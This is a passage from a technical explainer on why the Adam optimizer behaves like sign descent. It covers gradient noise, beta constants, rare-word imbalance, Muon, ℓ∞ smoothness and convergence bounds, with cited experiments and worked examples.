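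The second parameter also takes about a third of its steps in the wrong direction, because with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ its first moment fluctuates around 0.01 with a standard deviation of about 0.023. Sign descent without averaging would make no progress on this parameter on average, since half the gradients are positive and half are negative.

Balles and Hennig calculated which multiplier brings a noisy sign closest to the true sign in expected squared distance. If the noisy sign is right with probability $\rho$, the best multiplier is $2\rho - 1$, which is 1 when the sign is always right and 0 when it is right half the time. Adam's shrinkage factor is close to this when the noise is Gaussian. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the size of the mean gradient, the best multiplier is 0.68 and Adam's is 0.71. If the standard deviation is ten times the size of the mean, they are 0.08 and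 0.10. The match only suggests a reason for Adam's factor, because the calculation is for the sign of a single gradient and Adam uses the sign of an average.

### Batch size, averaging constants and ε

Larger batches reduce the noise, which moves Adam towards sign descent. If the examples are independent, making the batch 100 times as large cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth. For the second parameter above, that lowers the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the average step from a tenth of the learning rate to about 0.71 of it. Another hundredfold increase in batch size raises it to 0.995.

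The averaging constants matter because the two moments can average over different numbers of steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the first moment mostly reflects the last ten or so steps, while with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the second reflects about the last thousand. Suppose a noiseless gradient has long been 1 and then drops to a steady 0.1. Fifty steps later, $m$ has nearly reached 0.1, but $\sqrt v$ is still about 0.98, so the parameter moves by only 0.11 times the learning rate. With $\beta_2 = 0.9$, it would move by 0.85 times the learning rate. If the gradient grows instead, $v$ can lag so far behind that the step exceeds the learning rate and $v - m^2$ is negative, and so can't be interpreted as a variance.

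Equal constants remove the problem. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, substituting the two update rules gives

$$v_t - m_t^2 = \beta\,(v_{t-1} - m_{t-1}^2) + \beta(1-\beta)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})^2 .$$

The right-hand side is a running sum of squared differences between each new gradient and the average so far. It can't be negative, so the step never exceeds the learning rate. Orvieto and Gower (2025) prove in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* that Adam can be interpreted exactly this way only when the constants are equal.

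Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, measured how much this matters in training. They trained a small network on digit images with full-batch Adam and looked only at parameters whose gradient had kept its sign for 1,000 steps. They split each update into the gradient's sign, a term for the lag between the two memories, and a remainder. With both constants at 0.9, the sign made up 97.7% of the update. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.99 lowered the sign's share to 62.5%. At 0.999 its share was 41.6%, and the lag term made up 45.0%. When both constants were 0.99 or 0.999, the sign's share was about 75%, so equal constants alone do not guarantee near-pure sign descent. These figures come from the setting most favourable to sign descent, with no sampling noise and no recent sign changes.

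In language-model training, noise usually dominates the gradients. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Adam with equal constants and modelled the gradients as Gaussian noise around a small mean. They calculated an average shrinkage factor of about 0.18 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.13 for $\beta = 0.95$. The ratios they recorded while pretraining and fine-tuning models of up to about a billion parameters stayed close to the Gaussian model's prediction. A typical parameter in such a network is therefore more like the second parameter in the example than the first. Adam can still resemble sign descent if the shrinkage is similar across parameters, because a shared factor only rescales the learning rate.

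A large $\epsilon$ makes Adam behave less like sign descent and more like gradient descent. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.01 moves by 0.91 of the learning rate, but one with a steady gradient of 0.00001 moves by only 0.01 of it. Orvieto and Gower varied $\epsilon$ in a language model with 160 million parameters and found little difference between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$. The model became clearly worse only at $10^{-3}$.

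### Does noise explain Adam's advantage?

Adam trains transformers far better than SGD does, while on image networks the two are often close. *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on a small batch and the gradient on the full data set. The size of this error looked roughly Gaussian for image models but had a heavy-tailed distribution for language models, meaning that very large errors occasionally occurred. One such error can move SGD's parameters far in the wrong direction. Adam limits how far any parameter moves in one step, so it should suffer less.

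If this were the main reason, the gap should close as the batch grows, because a batch containing the whole data set has no sampling error. Kunstner and colleagues tested this on five tasks. They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a small transformer on the Penn Treebank text collection, and a larger one on WikiText-2, and they fine-tuned a pretrained model to answer questions from the SQuAD data set. They used five batch sizes per task. On Penn Treebank, for example, the batches held 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 26,520 sequences, the last being 99.85% of the data. They tuned the learning rate separately for every batch size, repeated each run with three random seeds, and compared the optimizers by training loss.

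The gap between Adam and SGD did not close as batch size increased, and on the language tasks it grew. SGD gained little from the less noisy gradients, making about the same progress per step at most batch sizes, while Adam needed fewer steps to reach the same loss as batches grew. With full batches, Adam without momentum beat gradient descent with momentum on all three language tasks.

Large batches allow fewer steps for the same computation. The Penn Treebank runs took 165,900 steps at the smallest batch size and 3,200 at the largest. Kunstner and colleagues also compared runs matched by step count, and the gap still grew. The match was close on Penn Treebank (3,320 steps against 3,200) but poor on SQuAD (2,741 against 60). Their full-batch runs may also show only the early part of training. The transformers used dropout, which adds its own noise by randomly switching off parts of the network,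 but turning it off did not change the pattern.

They then tried two simpler optimizers, normalized gradient descent and sign descent. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. Sign descent changes both. In small batches, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD. In full batches, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, and on some problems it beat Adam. Normalized gradient descent improved on SGD but levelled off earlier. Unlike sign descent, it is rotation-equivariant. On these tasks, changing only the length of the step did not work as well as also changing its direction by treating each coordinate separately.

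Kunstner and colleagues found that most of Adam's advantage on transformers remains without heavy-tailed noise, though they acknowledge that such noise may still affect training with small batches.

### What sign descent leaves unexplained

Most language-model training uses batches much smaller than the data set, so the full-batch result doesn't show how well sign descent can replace Adam in practice. Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models to find out. The table gives their results for models with 160 million parameters trained on 3.2 billion tokens, with each optimizer tuned separately. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

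| Optimizer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 |
| Signum (sign of the averaged gradient) | 23.23 |
| RMSProp, without momentum | 27.04 |
| SGD with each momentum entry clipped | 33.40 |
| Sign descent, without momentum | 36.78 |
| SGD with the whole gradient clipped to length 1 | 37.76 |
| SGD | 53.62 |

Signum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam, while sign descent without momentum closes about half. Signum averages the gradients before taking the sign, which lets the noise cancel. Taking the signs first and then averaging them, as Kunstner and colleagues did, gave worse results in Orvieto and Gower's runs.

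The last 4% matters for training time, since Adam reaches Signum's final perplexity with three quarters of the training budget. With equal constants, the two methods differ only in the shrinkage factor, so variation in that factor, across parameters or over time, should explain the remaining gap. Orvieto and Gower tried replacing the variance estimate with a fixed constant in Signum's denominator, which helped little or not at all. In a small quadratic problem, they saw the variance estimate change during training and differ between groups of parameters.

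An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020), Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux randomly shuffled Adam's shrinkage factors among the parameters, so that each parameter kept its own sign but received another's factor. This version performed very similarly to Adam, and they concluded that Adam's performance comes mostly from the sign. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that they could round the ratio behind each factor to one of 16 values with little loss in performance. The findings are compatible if the factors have only a small effect and need only be roughly right. A difference of 1.4 in perplexity matters to someone paying for a large training run, but it is small compared with the 30-point gap between Signum and SGD.

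Replacing all the factors with one constant turns Adam into Signum with a rescaled learning rate. Zhou and colleagues used this to predict how the best learning rates of the two optimizers differ. In a model with 20 million parameters, their rescaled Signum did best at about the same learning rates as Adam, while ordinary Signum needed smaller ones, and the gap grew as $\beta$ rose.

Setting $\beta_2 = \beta_1$ also seems to do little harm. In Orvieto and Gower's runs at different batch sizes, it was never more than 0.3 points of perplexity worse than the best alternative they tried. At about 410 million parameters, it beat the usual choice of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Theory doesn't clearly single out this setting, however. *How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (Nguyen, 2025) derives worst-case guarantees for gradients chosen by an adversary. If the adversary must fix the gradients in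 advance, the best choice is $\beta_1 = \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which pairs 0.9 with 0.81, but this is no longer the best if the adversary can react to the optimizer.

### Rare words

None of this explains why following the sign works better than following the gradient on language tasks in particular. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) attributes the advantage to word frequencies. The $k$-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. Each rare word contributes almost nothing to the loss, but together the many rare words make up a large share of the data.

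Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest tokens, but Adam made progress on all ten.

Their simplest model of this gives each word one parameter $w_k$ and weights its loss by the word's frequency $\pi_k$:

$$f(w) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \tfrac12 w_k^2 .$$

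Gradient descent multiplies $w_k$ by $1 - \eta\pi_k$ at each step. Suppose the most common word has a frequency of 0.05 and a rare one 0.00005. A learning rate of 20 brings the common word's parameter to zero in one step, and a rate above 40 would make it diverge. But at a rate of 20, the rare word's parameter shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes almost 700 steps to halve. The step size in sign descent does not depend on $\pi_k$. If both parameters start at 1 and move by 0.01 per step, both reach zero after 100 steps.

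To check that frequency was the cause and not some other feature of text or transformers, Kunstner and colleagues created the same imbalance in image data. They took MNIST, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping barcodes on existing images. On the original data, gradient descent and Adam both drove the loss to zero. On the altered data, Adam learned both the common and the rare classes, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare ones, which made up half of the images. A ResNet, a standard image network, behaved similarly on a version of ImageNet with class frequencies proportional to $1/k$. The effect also appeared in a linear model with random inputs.

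Many of these runs used the full data set at every step, so small batches missing rare classes does not fully explain why those classes were learned slowly. When Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small transformer, sign descent performed about as well as Adam, while normalizing the gradient's length helped much less. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

They don't claim that imbalance is the whole explanation, and it doesn't always slow gradient descent. If different examples' inputs are nearly perpendicular, the model can learn each example independently, and gradient descent fits rare classes quickly too.

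### Why the axes matter in the output layer

The output matrix has one row per word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities $p_k$. For a single example with residual-stream vector $x$ and correct next word $y$, the gradient for row $k$ is

$$(p_k - \mathbf 1[y = k])\,x ,$$

where the bracket is 1 if $k$ is the correct word and 0 otherwise. Once the model has begun to recognise a word, most of its row's gradient comes from the examples in which that word is correct. The average gradient is then roughly proportional to the word's frequency. Kunstner and colleagues show that the curvature of the loss along the row is also roughly proportional to it. Dividing by the size of past gradients therefore gives rare words the larger relative steps that their low curvature allows.

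This works because each coordinate in the standard basis belongs to a single word. Suppose a common word and a rare one have gradients 1 and 0.001 in one column of the output matrix. Adam's first step moves both weights by $\eta$. If we rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become 0.706 and 0.708. Nearly all of both values now comes from the common word's gradient, and Adam again moves each coordinate by $\eta$. Rotating the step back gives $1.41\eta$ for the common word and nothing for the rare one.

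The columns of the output matrix correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no such meaning. The frequency argument justifies a separate step size for each word, but not for each number in a word's row. Pooling Adam's second moments within each row would give each word its own step size and make the update equivariant to rotations of the residual stream.

Balles and Hennig had already seen how much sign descent depends on this kind of alignment. They compared it with SGD on 100-dimensional quadratic problems. When a few directions were much steeper than the rest, sign descent was clearly better if those directions lay along the axes, but the two methods performed about equally if the problem was rotated at random.

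Kunstner and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a linear classifier in which every example of a class has the same input, a different basis vector for each class. With very small steps, the loss on class $k$ falls like $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent, so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency. As they point out, putting the inputs on the axes favours sign descent, and the proof doesn't cover classes that the axes don't separate.

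### Muon learns rare associations better

Inside the network there is usually no reason for one axis to stand for one word or fact. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of optimizer affects how well a network learns rare facts. It treats a weight matrix as an associative memory, which maps a vector for a question (where is the United Nations headquarters?) to a vector for its answer (New York City). One can store a question vector $b$ and its answer vector $a$ by adding $ab^\top$ to the matrix. If the vectors of different facts are perpendicular, each fact has its own singular direction in the gradient, and common facts have larger singular values. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to one, so a rare fact gets as large an update as a common one.

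We can compare Muon and Adam on a common fact with weight 1 and a rare fact with weight 0.001. Suppose first that the common fact has $a = b = (1,0)$ and the rare fact has $a = b = (0,1)$. Up to sign, the gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001. Muon's step and Adam's first step are both the identity matrix times the learning rate, so each optimizer learns the two facts equally fast.

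Now rotate the facts, so that the common one has $a = b = (0.707, 0.707)$ and the rare one has $a = b = (0.707, -0.707)$. The gradient becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5005 & 0.4995 \\ 0.4995 & 0.5005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries are positive, so Adam's first step is a matrix of ones. Multiplying it by the rare fact's question vector gives zero, so the network learns nothing about the rare fact from this step. Muon's step is still the identity, which maps the rare question to the rare answer.

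Wang and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer linear memory, Muon learns common and rare facts at similar rates whatever vectors represent them, while Adam's errors can differ widely between facts, depending on the vectors. In experiments on a task where some facts appeared much more often than others, both optimizers learned the common facts well, but Muon learned the rare ones better.

They also tested which parts of a 160-million-parameter transformer benefit most from Muon. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, barely helped (3.89). Using it for the feed-forward matrices and the attention matrices that carry content (value and output) gave 3.59, most of the full improvement. Earlier research had identified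 these as the matrices in which transformers store facts, so the result fits the account, although it doesn't show by itself that rare facts produced the gain.

An optimizer can thus learn rare items effectively without a separate step size for each coordinate. Adam does so when the axes separate common items from rare ones, while Muon finds the separate directions from the gradient itself. But Wang and colleagues kept Adam for the embedding and output matrices in all of these runs, so they did not test Muon where the axes correspond to words.

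## The ℓ∞ geometry that Adam exploits

Suppose we limit how far each parameter may move in one step and ask which step lowers the loss most. For a small step $\Delta$, the loss changes by about $g\cdot\Delta = \sum_i g_i\Delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no entry of $\Delta$ may exceed $\eta$ in size, each term of this sum is at least $-\eta|g_i|$, and it takes that value when $\Delta_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. We can choose the entries independently, so the best step moves every parameter by the full $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient. This is sign descent, and the predicted fall in the loss is

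$$\eta\sum_i|g_i| = \eta\,\lVert g\rVert_1 .$$

Sign descent is steepest descent under the ℓ∞ norm because it gives the best step when the largest absolute entry is limited. If we instead limit the step's Euclidean length, moving one parameter further leaves less length for the rest, and the best step is a multiple of the gradient. If we limit the sum of the absolute entries, the best step moves only the parameter with the steepest slope. For the gradient $(3,1)$, the predicted decreases in the loss are $4\eta$ for sign descent, $3.16\eta$ for gradient descent and $3\eta$ for the single-parameter step. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) uses the same kind of minimization to bring sign updates, orthogonal updates such as Muon's and several other families into one framework.

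### The cube of allowed steps

The steps with no entry larger than $\eta$ in absolute value fill a cube around the current point (a square if there are two parameters). Sign descent goes to one of the cube's corners unless some slope is exactly zero. The steps of length at most $\eta$ fill a ball. Rotating the loss changes its orientation relative to the cube, whose faces stay perpendicular to the axes, but makes no difference relative to the ball, which looks the same from every side. A steep direction that pointed at the middle of a face may now point at a corner, which is $\sqrt d$ times as far from the centre.

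Rotation can increase the predicted fall. Turning the gradient $(3,1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 2.83)$, and the predicted fall rises from $4\eta$ to $4.24\eta$. With many parameters the increase can be much larger, since spreading a gradient evenly over $d$ axes can multiply its ℓ1 norm by up to $\sqrt d$. If only slopes mattered, sign descent would often do better after a random rotation. Rotation hurts sign descent because of curvature, which the linear prediction ignores.

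### Smoothness under the ℓ∞ norm

The linear prediction is accurate only if the slopes change little during the step. Theorems about optimizers usually assume a limit on this change, called smoothness. The standard version measures both the step and the change in the gradient by ordinary length. The version suited to sign descent measures the step by its largest entry and the change in the gradient by its ℓ1 norm:

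$$\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\rVert_1 \;\le\; L_\infty\,\lVert x-y\rVert_\infty \quad\text{for all } x, y .$$

For example, if every parameter moves by at most 0.01, the absolute changes in the slopes sum to at most $0.01L_\infty$. The ℓ1 norm appears because it gives the largest effect a change in the gradient can have on a step inside the cube.

This assumption limits how wrong the linear prediction can be. Partway through a step, the gradient has changed by at most the same fraction of $L_\infty\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty$. Averaging over the step gives a factor of one half:

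$$f(w+\Delta) \;\le\; f(w) + g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12 L_\infty\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty^2 .$$

A step of sign descent therefore lowers the loss by at least $\eta\lVert g\rVert_1 - \tfrac12L_\infty\eta^2$.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, determines $L_\infty$. For a quadratic bowl $f(w) = \tfrac12w^\top Aw$, the Hessian is $A$ everywhere, and $L_\infty$ is the largest value of $s^\top As$ over the corners of the cube, the vectors $s$ with entries ±1. If $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, the loss is a long valley along the second axis, and all four corners give $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$. Rotating the loss by 45 degrees aligns the steep direction with one diagonal of the square and the flat direction with the other. The two corners on the steep diagonal then give 2.00, and the two on the flat diagonal give 0.02. Since $L_\infty$ is the largest of these values, it rises from 1.01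 to 2.00.

Sign descent often steps to that worst corner. The steep direction accounts for most of the gradient unless the current point is already close to the valley floor. In the rotated problem, this steep component determines the sign of both gradient entries, so the step goes straight across the valley. The standard smoothness constant $L_2$, the largest curvature in any direction, equals 1 in both orientations.

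### The convergence bound for sign descent

Xie and colleagues prove that if sign descent runs for $T$ steps on a loss with ℓ∞ smoothness constant $L_\infty$, using the exact gradient, then

$$\min_t \lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{f(w_0)-\min f}{T\eta} + \frac{L_\infty\eta}{2} .$$

The left side is the smallest ℓ1 norm of the gradient during the run. The theorem uses the gradient to measure progress because the loss may not be convex, and there is no simple guarantee of reaching the minimum of a non-convex loss. The first term on the right is the most the loss could fall, divided by the product of the number of steps and the step size, so it shrinks as training continues. The second term comes from the fixed step size. Near a minimum, sign descent keeps stepping by $\eta$ and overshoots, so taking more steps does not reduce this term.

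The proof uses the fact that each step lowers the loss by at least $\eta\lVert g_t\rVert_1 - \tfrac12L_\infty\eta^2$. The total decrease over $T$ steps is at most $f(w_0)-\min f$, because the loss cannot fall below its minimum. Summing over the steps, dividing by $T\eta$ and rearranging bounds the average of $\lVert g_t\rVert_1$ by the right side. The smallest $\lVert g_t\rVert_1$ is no larger than the average, so it satisfies the same bound.

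The step size that balances the two terms gives

$$\min_t \lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2L_\infty\,(f(w_0)-\min f)}{T}} .$$

Guaranteeing a gradient half as large takes four times as many steps, and the number of steps is also proportional to $L_\infty$. If the loss starts 1 above its minimum, 100 steps guarantee a gradient of at most 0.142 in the valley along the axis. The same guarantee takes 198 steps in the rotated valley.

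A factor of two is the most that rotation can cost in two dimensions. To see how much larger the effect can be in high dimensions, it helps to compare sign descent with gradient descent over a single step. At the best step size, the guaranteed decreases are

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1^2}{2L_\infty}\ \text{ for sign descent}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}{2L_2}\ \text{ for gradient descent.}$$

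Consider a quadratic in 1,000 dimensions with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.001 in all the others, at a point where all gradient entries have the same size. Then $\lVert g\rVert_1^2$ is 1,000 times $\lVert g\rVert_2^2$. If the steep direction lies along an axis, $L_\infty$ is about 2 and $L_2$ is 1, so the guarantee for sign descent is about 500 times better than the one for gradient descent. If the steep direction points toward a corner of the cube, $L_\infty$ is 1,000 and sign descent loses this advantage. It also loses the advantage if the gradient has only one nonzero entry, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are then equal.

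*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* draws a similar comparison and finds that sign descent is favoured when the Hessian's large entries lie mostly on the diagonal and its largest eigenvalue is much larger than the average one. (The eigenvalues are the curvatures along the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to each other.) The example has both properties before the rotation. The rotation preserves the eigenvalues, but afterwards the large entries no longer lie mostly on the diagonal.

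### The (1,1)-norm of the Hessian

Computing $L_\infty$ directly is infeasible for a network. A cube in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, and *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* notes that finding the worst one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The theorem also requires the largest value over all possible parameter settings, not only those reached during training.

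Xie and colleagues therefore measure a simpler quantity, the (1,1)-norm of the Hessian, which is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries:

$$\lVert A\rVert_{1,1} = \sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}| .$$

At any corner $s$, $s^\top As$ adds up the entries of $A$ with some of the signs flipped, so it can't exceed the norm, which is the sum of their absolute values. For $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ the norm is 1.01. Rotating by 45 degrees gives a matrix with two diagonal entries of 0.505 and two off-diagonal entries of size 0.495, which raises the norm to 2.00. In this small example the norm equals $L_\infty$ in both orientations.

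Rotations preserve the sum of the diagonal, which is still 1.01, so the whole increase in the (1,1)-norm comes from the off-diagonal entries. These describe how moving one parameter changes the slope along another. If no curvature is negative, the (1,1)-norm is at least the sum of the diagonal, and equals it when the Hessian is diagonal, meaning the directions of curvature lie along the axes.

A network's Hessian has too many entries to store. Xie and colleagues estimate the sum of the entries' absolute values by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require building the matrix. They draw each vector's entries from a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. A weighted sum of independent draws from this distribution is also Cauchy, and its median absolute value is the sum of the absolute weights. The median absolute value of each entry of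 the product is therefore the ℓ1 norm of the corresponding row of the Hessian. Xie and colleagues estimate each norm by taking the median over many products, then add the estimates. Gaussian vectors would give the ℓ2 norms instead. The number of products needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

### Adam without momentum

The theorem for sign descent assumes exact gradients, and noise can make sign descent fail outright. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 11 in one batch out of ten and −1 in the other nine. The average is 0.2, so the parameter should decrease, but sign descent increases it in nine batches out of ten.

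Adam's second moment fixes this if it averages over many batches. Then $\sqrt v$ stays close to 3.6, the root-mean-square gradient, so Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and preserves their relative sizes. The average step is in the right direction, and its size is $0.2/3.6$, or about 0.06, times the learning rate.

The main theorem of Xie and colleagues covers this case, Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$ and a positive $\beta_2$, which is essentially RMSProp. The proof has to handle steps much larger than the learning rate, which sign descent never takes. After a long run of tiny gradients, one large gradient can move a parameter by up to $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate, or about 32 times at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Assuming that every step could be this large would give a very weak bound. But a large gradient also raises the second moment, which shortens the steps after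 it. Over a long run, a parameter's mean squared step is therefore not much above the squared learning rate, provided its second moment does not grow enormously.

This argument follows each parameter separately, so it needs a separate smoothness constant $h_i$ for each one:

$$|\nabla_i f(x)-\nabla_i f(y)| \;\le\; h_i\,\lVert x-y\rVert_\infty .$$

The sum of the $h_i$ takes the place of $L_\infty$. It is never smaller, and for a quadratic it equals the (1,1)-norm exactly. With exact gradients, the bound then has the same form as the one for sign descent, up to a constant factor and a small term from the second moment's starting value. With noise it becomes, apart from another such term,

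$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac RT} + \sqrt{\sigma}\left(\frac RT\right)^{1/4} + \sigma\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)^{1/4}\right), \qquad R = \big(f(w_0)-\min f\big)\sum_i h_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ adds up the standard deviations of the noise in all the gradient entries.

The last term shrinks most slowly as $T$ grows, and it does not depend on curvature. So when noise is large, as it usually is in language-model training, or when training is long, the bound depends mainly on $\sigma$ and little on ℓ∞ smoothness. The noisy bound also requires $1-\beta_2$ to be of order $(\log T)/T$. For 100,000 steps, that suggests a $\beta_2$ of about 0.9999, which is above the usual range, though the theory does not specify the constant factor.

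Xie and colleagues also leave momentum out of their analysis. They say the analysis extends to a positive $\beta_1$, but the bound then gets worse by powers of $1/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 10 at the usual setting. They omitted this extension partly because it could not explain why momentum helps so much in practice, and they suggest that their assumptions miss some important feature of the loss of transformers.

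They also prove a version for optimizers that share one second moment among a block of parameters. With one parameter per block this is Adam, and with a single block it is AdaSGD. The constant for AdaSGD is $d$ times the largest curvature, which rotation does not change. Comparing the constants suggests, as a rule of thumb, that Adam should be faster than AdaSGD when the (1,1)-norm divided by $d$ is well below the largest curvature. However, Adam's guarantee bounds $\lVert g\rVert_1$, while AdaSGD's bounds $\sqrt d\,\lVert g\rVert_2$, which is larger unless all the gradient entries have the same magnitude. The rule can therefore make Adam look better than it is when a few entries dominate the gradient.

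### A quadratic problem with 1,000 parameters

To test the rule, Xie and colleagues ran both optimizers on a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions. Eleven directions had curvature 1, and the rest had curvatures $1/2^2, 1/3^2$ and so on, down to $1/990^2$. The researchers started with all these directions along the axes, then applied four rotations, each larger than the last. Every run took 100 steps from a matching starting point. They tuned the learning rate for each setting and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

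| Optimizer and rotation | (1,1)-norm per dimension | Final loss, $\beta_1=\beta_2=0$ | Final loss, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no rotation | 0.012 | 0.00022 | 0.00002 |
| Adam, smallest rotation | 0.083 | 0.00314 | 0.00066 |
| Adam, second rotation | 0.507 | 0.00567 | 0.00134 |
| Adam, third rotation | 1.237 | 0.00751 | 0.00183 |
| Adam, largest rotation | 2.599 | 0.00978 | 0.00254 |
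| AdaSGD, any rotation | any | 0.00887 | 0.00405 |

With both constants at zero, Adam is sign descent and AdaSGD is gradient descent with a normalized step length. The final loss of sign descent rose with the (1,1)-norm at every rotation. It was 14 times as high after the smallest rotation as with no rotation, and 44 times as high after the largest. AdaSGD needed only one set of runs because it is rotation-equivariant.

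The largest curvature is 1, so by the rule of thumb the crossover should be at a (1,1)-norm of 1 per dimension. Sign descent was slightly ahead of AdaSGD at 1.24 and slightly behind at 2.60. Both gaps are about the size of the variation between seeds, so the crossover is roughly where predicted, but the experiment does not locate it precisely. With momentum and a second moment, the order of the Adam runs was the same, but the crossover disappeared, and Adam beat AdaSGD even after the largest rotation, 0.00254 to 0.00405.

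The (1,1)-norm itself may be part of the reason, because it equals $L_\infty$ when the curvature lies along the axes but overstates it after a thorough rotation. No corner of the cube is further than $\sqrt{1000}$ from the centre, and no direction has curvature above 1, so $L_\infty$ cannot exceed 1,000, or 1 per dimension, under any rotation. A (1,1)-norm of 2.6 per dimension is therefore at least 2.6 times $L_\infty$.

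### From a bound to an explanation

These results suggest that Adam is fast because neural network losses have a small ℓ∞ smoothness constant in the standard basis. For that to follow from the theorem and the quadratic, the constant must also be small for real networks, and rotations that slow Adam must raise it. Measurements on networks mostly fit these conditions, but Zhang and colleagues found one kind of rotation that raised the (1,1)-norm of GPT-2's Hessian while Adam trained slightly better. The explanation also assumes that an optimizer with a better bound is actually faster.

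The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not justify that last assumption. It guarantees a minimum rate of progress on any loss with the given constant, but progress on a particular loss can be much faster. In the rotated valley, the bound uses the worst corner, with a value of 2.00, even when the signs of the gradient point to a corner with a value of 0.02. Showing that Adam slows down because $L_\infty$ grows would also take a lower bound, or evidence that training regularly meets the worst case.

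Recent theory gives a specific reason to distrust comparisons of upper bounds. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Geometries*, point out that sign descent and Adam depend on different constants. Sign descent depends on $L_\infty$. Adam without momentum depends on what they call adaptive smoothness, the smallest possible sum $\sum_i d_i$ of curvature limits for the separate parameters such that

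$$\big|\Delta^\top\nabla^2f(w)\,\Delta\big| \;\le\; \sum_i d_i\Delta_i^2 \quad\text{for every } w \text{ and every step } \Delta .$$

If the best limits $d_i$ were known in advance, they could be used to set a fixed step size for each parameter. Adam's bound matches the guarantee for this ideal choice up to logarithmic factors, even though Adam computes its step sizes from the gradients. This result describes Adam's advantage more directly than the comparison with sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and doesn't use separate limits.

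Adaptive smoothness is never smaller than $L_\infty$ and can be up to $d$ times as large, so with exact gradients, sign descent has a better upper bound than RMSProp. But in Orvieto and Gower's language-model runs, RMSProp without momentum did much better than sign descent. Gradient noise may explain the difference, since those runs used small batches. If so, the noise-free constants that the ℓ∞ explanation relies on are not enough to determine which method trains faster.

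The adaptive constant also never exceeds AdaSGD's constant, which is $d$ times the largest curvature. With this sharper measure, no rotation can make Adam's bound worse than AdaSGD's. If rotated Adam trains more slowly than AdaSGD, comparing the two constants cannot explain why.

*A Tale of Two Geometries* finds that the stronger assumption, adaptive smoothness, allows faster convergence. On convex losses with exact gradients, adding Nesterov momentum to an adaptive optimizer brings the excess loss down roughly as $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps. An older result shows that no gradient-based method can guarantee much better than $1/T$ under ℓ∞ smoothness alone, because ℓ∞ smoothness measures gradients in the ℓ1 norm, which averaging does little to reduce. For example, the average of $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ has length 0.58, but its ℓ1 norm is still 1. Adaptive smoothness avoids this problem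 because its separate limits measure gradients with weighted versions of ordinary length. This might be a first step towards explaining why momentum helps Adam. However, the method analysed in the paper adds up all past squared gradients instead of averaging them with decay, as Adam does, and the result does not cover non-convex losses such as those of neural networks.

Another proof includes Adam's own form of momentum. *Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective* (2025) treats each step as a sign multiplied by a bounded factor, and shows that with large enough $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ the average Euclidean norm of the gradient shrinks as $1/T^{1/4}$. SGD has the same dependence on $T$, with or without momentum, so the proof shows that Adam converges but not why it would be faster. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026)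 also starts from Adam's resemblance to sign descent, but studies which solution training approaches rather than how quickly it approaches it.

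## Training networks in rotated coordinates

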